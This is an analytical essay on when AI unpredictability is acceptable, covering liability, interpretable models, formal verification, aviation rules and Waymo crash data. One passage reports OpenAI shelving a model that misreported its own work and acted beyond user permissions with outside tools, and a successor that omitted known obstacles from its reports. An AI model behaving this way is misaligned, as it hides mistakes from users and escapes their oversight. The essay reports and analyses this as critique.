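Many errors do little damage. If a music service recommends a dull song, the listener skips it. When somebody will notice a mistake and can undo it, a company can reasonably release a system and fix problems as they appear.

OpenAI's advice on its model GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working and state what it assumed, but to check with the user before an irreversible or destructive action. This is sensible, but the model must still judge which actions are irreversible, and it can get that wrong too.

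The arithmetic of cheap mistakes is also treacherous. Take an invented firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails. Each draft saves five minutes, and one draft in 20 needs 15 minutes of repair. The average saving is

5 − 15/20 = 4.25 minutes

Now suppose that one draft in 10,000 contains an error that nobody notices, such as a wrong figure in a contract, and that sorting it out takes 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. Spread over 10,000 drafts, that costs another six minutes per draft:

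4.25 − 60,000/10,000 = −1.75 minutes

The chatbot now wastes time on average, although 19 drafts in 20 are fine and nearly all of the rest are easy to fix. If the firm had first tested it on 500 drafts, it would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the serious error. The argument that mistakes are acceptable because they do little harm therefore depends on the worst errors also doing little harm, or on somebody catching them in time, and a record of harmless errors is poor evidence for that.

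Developers may also misjudge what counts as harmless. Vakkuri and colleagues found that their interviewees thought of harm mainly as physical injury and often ignored wider effects. Some believed that a purely digital system, such as a tool for analysing business data, could do no direct harm even if it went wrong. Yet a company might well close a branch or dismiss staff because of such a tool's output.

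### Who accepts the risk and who pays

All four arguments depend on weighing benefits against harms, and they are easiest to accept when the person who benefits also bears the harm. A programmer who lets an agent edit her own files can decide whether the help is worth the risk, but a pedestrian near a delivery robot hasn't agreed to the risk and doesn't benefit from the delivery.

The practitioners interviewed had taken steps to prevent harm, but they ultimately passed the responsibility to their users. Doctors, for instance, were supposed to assess the system's output critically and make their own decisions. But the practitioners also thought that users had little need to see how the systems worked, or wouldn't understand it. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that these two attitudes conflict. One developer wondered how to make users aware that the information would not always be perfect,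 and admitted to not having really spoken with users.

The law decides who pays when something does go wrong. In 2022 Fernández Llorca and colleagues set out three routes by which a victim can seek compensation:

- Under *fault-based liability*, the victim has to prove that somebody caused the damage deliberately or through carelessness.
- Under *product liability*, as the EU understands it, nobody need have been careless, but the victim has to prove that the product was defective when it went on the market and that the defect caused the damage.
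- Under *strict liability*, the victim only has to prove that a risk for which the other party answers has come about.

Under strict liability, the law lets people do something dangerous for their own purposes, but they must bear the loss if it causes harm. If the same principle applied to AI, a firm could accept as much unpredictability as it liked, at its own expense.

The other two routes are hard to use against a learned system. Many companies may have contributed to it, from those that collected and labelled the data to the maker of the finished product. Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that even if the defendant cooperated fully and handed over the documentation, training data and logs, an expert could still find it very difficult to prove fault or a defect.

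In American law especially, a victim may need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Underspecification complicates this requirement. The drone's vision system might have detected the victim if the developers had retrained it from another random seed, but they could not have known from the ordinary test which seed to choose. A court could fairly doubt whether a different seed counts as an alternative design.

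This affects which systems firms release, as well as who gets compensation. Suppose a firm's delivery drones save it €2 million a year but cause €3 million of damage to bystanders, so that overall they do more harm than good. If the victims can prove only a fifth of their losses in court, the firm pays €0.6 million and gains €1.4 million. If it has to pay for all the damage, it loses €1 million a year, so it will ground the drones or make them safer. If the damage were €1 million, the drones would be worth flying under either rule, but under the first the bystanders would bear €0.8 million of the losses.

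A firm that considers some unpredictability acceptable may therefore be right about its own share of the losses. Legal experts have proposed shifting more of the cost back to firms, either through strict liability or by requiring the defendant to disprove fault. Fernández Llorca and colleagues agree that the law should lighten the victims' burden of proof. Compensation is a limited remedy because it comes after the injury, and some injuries can't be repaired.

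### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to accept some unpredictability, but in September 2026 it decided that one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had too much. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release because of internal safety tests, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

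Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*, in that it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Misreporting work and exceeding permissions both undermine the case for accepting some unpredictability. Users can undo a minor mistake only if they know about it, and an agent that misreports its work hides the mistake from them. An agent that exceeds its permissions may get the right result in a way its user would have forbidden.

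According to Mint, Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up at an obstacle. An agent that asks before every step will rarely surprise anyone, but its user ends up doing much of the work. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. It is unclear whether that improvement caused the overstepping, but the trade-off makes it plausible.

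The tests worked here because OpenAI was already looking for these faults. In April 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the GPT-4o update. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that a developer will reject a model with serious known faults, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI also accepted some imperfection after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November, less than two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This seems related to the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, but this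 time OpenAI judged it acceptable.

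## The view that critical uses need a specification first

OpenAI decided whether to release its Astra models by testing them. Some engineers think that no amount of testing is enough for a critical use, such as controlling an aircraft or choosing which patients to admit to hospital. They want developers to start with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, and then show that the system will comply in every situation it could meet, including untested ones.

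### Programs that almost always work

The software engineer David Parnas made this case in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in *Communications of the ACM*. He objects to *heuristic* programs, which follow rules of thumb that experience supports but theory does not, and he counts machine-learning algorithms among them. He argues that people can use rules of thumb fairly safely because most people will ignore a rule that tells them to do something stupid, whereas a computer will follow it. He also warns that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them. A failure may then go unnoticed, and users who do notice it may be unable to carry on without the program.

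One of his stories is about a doctoral thesis on an AI program that built *parsers*, the parts of compilers that break code into its components. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, thought the thesis was good because the program solved a practical problem. Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, disagreed. He could prove that existing mathematical methods handled more grammars than the program did, and nobody could tell him which grammars it could handle, so its users had no way of knowing which ones it would fail on.

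Parnas accepts heuristics where they cannot produce an unacceptable result. A navigation program can use one to choose between routes that are all legal and open. A hospital's rota program can use one to decide which combinations of shifts to try first, as long as it keeps searching until it finds a rota that satisfies every rule or proves that none exists.

Elsewhere Parnas recommends using verifiable algorithms or changing the task. For example, when engineers could not build a robot that found tools in a heap, they had workers hand each tool to the robot, which recorded where it put them. That works in a factory, but a delivery firm can't reorganise a public street, and nobody has a verifiable algorithm for recognising pedestrians. Parnas also claimed that conventional mathematical algorithms outperform neural networks, which is no longer credible for images or language. In slides for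 a talk the following year, Parnas (2018) predicted that AI techniques would make software "even less trustworthy". He was fair to imply that software was already untrustworthy, since a lot of conventional software would also fail his standard.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks developers to use *interpretable* models, whose reasoning people can follow, instead of *black boxes*, which are either too complicated to follow or secret. This is a weaker requirement than a proof. Many developers keep the black box and add a simpler model that imitates it, which they call an explanation. Rudin objects that if the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original the other 10%. Even when the two agree, they may have reached the same answer in different ways.

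Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, COMPAS and the rule list had similar error rates.

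The short list is also harder to get wrong in practice. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of 130-entry forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^130 = 73%

compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

The comparison does not show that simple rules can replace a neural network. As Rudin herself notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Similar error rates also do not show that either method is accurate enough to justify keeping somebody in jail.

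Her broader argument starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. These are the near-ties that worried D'Amour and colleagues, and Rudin would break them by readability instead of by accident. CORELS does so by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

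Rudin offers this as a theory, and it is most convincing for tables of meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. For photographs, she describes networks that compare parts of a bird with parts of known birds and are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A user can see that such a network matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's, but the network also learned its own measure of similarity, which is harder to inspect.

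She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She concedes that applying this too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society. A milder version would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of patients, a neural network had a 0.86 chance of assigning a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. For logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors, the chance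 was 0.77.

The researchers still refused to use the network on patients. They had also trained a system of readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home.

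A same-distribution test could not have caught this. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that used the rule would predict their deaths better than one that ignored it. In that respect the rule was a structural fault, like the surgical ink. Using the model would have caused the harmful shift, because sending asthmatic patients home would have removed the care that made the prediction true. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model with this pattern is correct for a health insurer, which only wants to predict outcomes under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

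The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also survived more often because they received extra care, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home too.

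Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer readable method to another set of 14,199 patients from the project. The model has one curve for each of 46 facts about a patient, and ten more terms for pairs of facts. It adds up the values and converts the total into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the terms other than asthma add up to −1.0 for one patient, and that the model subtracts 0.4 for asthma. The total is then −1.4, which gives a predicted risk of 20%. A doctor who spots the error can set the asthma term to zero, which raises the risk to 27%, or to +0.4, which raises it to 35%.

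The readable model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for an opaque random forest. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so making the model readable seems to have reduced accuracy very little. The new model had learned the asthma rule again. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, possibly because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease, but that nobody realised this in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no such rules.

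The case shows that a dangerous pattern can improve a model's test score, and that people can find such a pattern by reading the model. Readable models are not necessarily safe, because they learned the asthma rule too, and reading the rules in the 1990s exposed one bad pattern while others went unnoticed. The reader also has to recognise that a pattern is bad. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but the new model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86, and the researchers could not tell whether it was real. Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network. The researchers inferred that the network had learned it because a simpler system had.

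Larger models are also harder to read. In the same paper, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has more than 4,000 terms. The researchers illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. A doctor could check one prediction that way, but would be unlikely to read thousands of curves to find another asthma rule.

### Proving a property of a small network

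Once somebody has found the asthma rule, they can require that changing "asthma" from no to yes never lowers the predicted risk. In a model that adds up separate terms, inspecting the few terms that involve asthma shows whether this holds for every possible patient, including those with combinations of symptoms that no hospital has seen.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for much more powerful systems. They argue that tests can find failures but cannot rule them out, and mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

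- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Unlike Rudin, they can tolerate an opaque system. People don't need to understand the system or even the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof.

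An invented network with two neurons shows what such a proof looks like. It decides whether a delivery van should brake, given the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v − d)

brake = h₁ − h₂

The van brakes if the result is above zero. The specification requires it to brake whenever the obstacle is at most 4 metres away and the speed is between 5 and 10 metres per second. In that range, 2v − d is at least 10 − 4 = 6, and v − d is at least 5 − 4 = 1. Both are positive, so the two maximums change nothing, and

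brake = (2v − d) − (v − d) = v

Since v is at least 5, the van always brakes. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of distance and speed, which no set of tests could do.

But d is the distance the sensor reports. If the sensor reports 30 metres when a child is 3 metres away, the network can leave the brakes off and still meet the specification. To prove that the van won't hit the child, the engineers would need a world model that covers the sensor, the brakes, the road surface and the child's movements. They can at least state that goal precisely, as a minimum distance between the van and any person. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't define what it means for its camera software to recognise an object correctly.

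### "Do not harm the patient"

The corresponding rule for a medical system is much harder to write. Surgery injures patients to help them, and chemotherapy makes them ill. A definition of harm would therefore have to compare what happened to the patient with what would have happened under another treatment, over some period, and weigh pain against years of life. Doctors and patients disagree about such comparisons.

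Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. The concept of harm is also vague in borderline cases. Their sketch of a specification for a medical system requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, which describe a good doctor but are not criteria a verifier could check.

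Engineers can replace "harm" with something measurable, such as exceeding a maximum dose for each drug. A verifier could prove that a system never exceeds the maximum, but a system that never prescribes anything would also pass. The researchers acknowledge that the specification then has the proxy problem too.

They therefore also recommend starting with narrow guarantees, such as a proof that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. Such guarantees seem much more realistic than a general proof of harmlessness and would still prevent some serious accidents.

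### A proof about the wrong world

The commonest objection is that a proof holds only in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the error probability at each step is one in a million, a 1,000-step task can be guaranteed to finish without error 99.9% of the time. At one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37%. The calculation depends on knowing the error probability, which is hardest to estimate in unfamiliar conditions.

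The researchers reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them openly so outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test score. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be seriously dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI system might have an accurate model that no person could read or audit. For human behaviour, they suggest that the world model should allow a range of possible actions instead of predicting one, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. They want a simpler backup system to take over if the world model turns out to be wrong.

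Proofs also take more computation as networks grow. The proof about the van was easy because both neurons were active throughout the range. If a verifier cannot determine whether a neuron is active, it may have to check both cases, and k such neurons give up to 2^k combinations. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools save time by calculating limits for each neuron separately, but these limits can be too loose to prove a property that is true. In the van's network, h₁ is at least 6 and h₂ is at most 10, so separate limits prove only that the brake value is at least −4.

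Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a great deal of highly specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. They hope that AI will take over much of this work. Present guarantees for networks are also modest. Certified robustness, for example, establishes that an answer is stable under small changes, but not that it is right. The 2026 experiments found that certified robustness can vary widely from seed to seed, so a developer who retrains a network has to verify it again and may get a worse result.

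Refusing an opaque system can also lead to deaths. If a readable model misses 15 dangerously ill patients in every 10,000 and a black box misses 10, using the readable model for a million patients means missing 500 more people. Unlike Parnas's rule, Rudin's largely avoids this problem, because it forbids a black box only where a readable model does as well.

The objection's weak point is the source of the two error rates. In the pneumonia project, they would have come from records of patients whom doctors had already treated, and the asthma rule made predictions on those records more accurate. A fair comparison would need a trial in which the model's advice affected patients' care. If the black box still did better in that trial, refusing it would be hard to defend.

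### Aircraft software

Commercial aviation already requires a specification first. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers must document what the software has to do, link each function to a written requirement, and show by testing that the software meets it. They must also examine how the software behaves when equipment fails or sensors send bad data. This process suits learned software poorly, because training sets the parameters and no engineer writes a requirement for each one.

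The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledges the problem in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and is writing rules to deal with it. The EU's AI Act (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, 2026) applies only partly to civil aviation and leaves the details to the industry's own regulations. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, which sets general standards for AI in aviation.

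Under EASA's framework, developers first specify a system's function and limits, including the conditions in which it is meant to work. They then have to provide evidence that it performs safely and reliably within those conditions. For the learned part, this includes evidence about its training and tests, and evidence that the training data represent the conditions. Developers also have to test the system's robustness, control changes to it and monitor it in service. This is stricter than requiring a good average score, but it does not prove that the system is safe. EASA's reason for not banning such software is that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

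The agency also relaxes its demands on a software tool if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. Such a tool may need no separate approval. This is similar to the use of heuristics that Parnas considers safe, because a bad suggestion gets through only if the check also fails.

A system's degree of independence also matters. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). A Level 2 system may take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a cockpit system, shown at EASA's conference in September 2026, that helps crews organise information and compare options while the pilot makes the decision. Public comments on the first proposal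 had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

The first proposal does not cover Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA extended its guidance to them in June 2026, but only in a draft concept paper.

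## Whether a good average record is enough: driverless cars

People who hold these four views disagree partly about values, such as how much risk a pedestrian should bear for somebody else's convenience. They also disagree about four matters of fact:

- whether unpredictability falls as systems become more capable
- whether a good average record is enough to justify relying on a system
- whether people can detect failures in time to act
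- whether people can limit the harm.

The tests of image classifiers, chatbots and agents produced mixed results on the first of these questions. Driverless taxis offer the best evidence on average records. They have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, and American companies must report their crashes to the government.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure, and that failures are independent of one another and have the same unknown probability p each time. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen by luck only 5% of the time:

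(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has had no failures in a number of independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by that number. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A car that has stopped correctly for 300 school buses in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%.

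In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, asked what this means for deaths on the road. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence that driverless cars are safe. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

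3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Each death along the way raises the requirement, as the equivalent calculation for more than zero failures shows.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
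| 3 | 711 million |

Even a good fleet can fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death, after which it would need to drive more miles to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout, but developers update driverless cars' software every few weeks or months, and a new version may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. Miles driven before an update therefore can't simply be added to miles driven after it. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, because most of the software carries over, but nobody can say exactly how much. Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty, since a million miles in Phoenix,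 for example, include almost no driving in snow.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its published safety data, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the RAND rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance.

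Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much better. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from a standard (Poisson) formula for random variation in a count, and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
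| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Differences this large cannot be due to chance. The count of serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists cases as unknown while the report is missing.

The larger uncertainty is in the column for human drivers. Waymo calculates those figures from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous. For injuries, it also assumes that people don't report 32% of crashes to the police. That is a rough national estimate, but without this correction the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 696 and the reduction would still be 74%.

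The human average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, and old cars without modern safety equipment. Many people would want to compare a driverless car with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The age of the cars is easier to allow for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

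In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper on its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found a similar pattern, with 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo produced or helped produce most of this evidence, and it has an obvious interest in the result. But it works from crash reports that it must file with the government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

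The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Companies have to report even trivial bumps, so its researchers read the reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The mileage still came from Waymo, since no other company published any. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

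The two sources agree less well about individual cities.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Reportable crashes, IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |

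Most of the variation in the reductions comes from Waymo's human benchmark, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's own injury rate is fairly similar in all four cities. The last two columns also measure different things, because a crash that only dents a bumper can count as reportable. IIHS warned that its Austin sample was small, and neither analysis gives a precise estimate of how much safer the taxis are than human drivers there.

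Empty cars complicate the comparison further, since a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint that covers every company's reports, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among crashes of comparable severity, 28% of those with driverless cars injured somebody, against 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an open airbag have fallen as much as injuries have. This seems to be a good argument that empty cars don't produce the whole benefit, though they may still produce some of the reduction in injuries.

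### Passing school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the waiting taxi was blocking the bus, and the older feature then moved the taxi forward, past the stop arm. The fault, present in all 3,067 cars, appeared only when the new predictions were combined with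 the older feature.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. In December it declared a formal recall.

The average record could not have revealed this fault, because nobody was hurt and the injury count did not change. Ordinary testing might have missed it too. If a new release fails at one school bus in 1,000, then by the rule of three its developers need about 3,000 encounters with buses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and another 3,000 for the next release. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened its investigation in October 2025. The faulty software was in wide use for roughly eight weeks, or 16 million miles. Even if there had been no deaths in that time, the rule of three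 would have excluded only a death rate above 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the rate in the RAND calculation.

Violations continued after the correction. On 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished installing it, Topka (2025) asked the company in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had agreed to the Austin school district's request to keep its taxis off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had by then documented 19 violations. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026, including some violations from after the recall.

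One of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

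In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

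Other recalls in 2026 concerned situations that are rare in ordinary driving. In May Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Another recall covered cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) also describes a collision in which a taxi was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view.

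The impressive comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it could not be used to judge whether the cars were ready for them. An operating limit, such as keeping cars off roads they handle badly, is one way to bound the harm from failures.

### Errors that people would not make

Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The share was 19% to 56% as large, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as another car hits them from behind, but driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. These figures don't measure how often crashes happen. They also rely on reports that the companies wrote, and a language model classified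 the crash types from those reports. But the pattern is plausible, because driverless cars never get drunk and always watch the road.

Driverless cars can fail in ways that no attentive person would. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found in its 2019 report that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

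Each change of label disrupted the software's prediction of where Herzberg was going. A program needs at least two positions, recorded at different times, to predict somebody's movement. Two observations a second apart are enough to show that a person eight metres to the left of a car's path, walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, will reach it in just under six seconds. But each time Uber's software changed the label, it stopped using the positions recorded under the old one. It repeatedly treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared, and calculated her path as if she were either standing still or travelling along the lane like a vehicle.

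The software detected the impending collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause.

A human driver might also have hit Herzberg in the dark, but one who saw her would have noticed that she was crossing, even without being able to tell whether she was a cyclist or a pedestrian. Her case would have counted as a success in a test of how reliably the sensors detected objects. Uber's car was an early prototype, and its record is weak evidence about today's taxis. The crash shows how a fault can lie between two components that both seem to work, as it did again with the school buses.

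### When every car has the same fault

The rule of three requires failures to be independent, so it doesn't apply to errors shared across a fleet. Suppose a city has 3,000 taxis. If humans drive them and each taxi has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident on any given day, there are about three incidents a day and very rarely more than ten. If software drives them and nothing goes wrong except on one day in 1,000, when some unusual condition makes every taxi fail, the average is still three incidents a day.

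If the city watches the driverless fleet for 300 days, there is a 74% chance that it sees no incident. Its statistician could then count 900,000 days of taxi driving without a failure and announce that the rate is at most 3/900,000, or one in 300,000. The true rate is 300 times higher. The statistician counted the taxis as separate trials when only the days were independent, and 300 days without an incident support only a bound of 3/300, or 1%.

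Real faults lie somewhere between these extremes. Waymo's cars did not all pass a school bus on the same morning, because the fault appeared only in particular circumstances. Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days, which nobody can do for the human drivers who passed the bus in Austin. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends on how quickly the company notices a fault and how much damage the fault does first.

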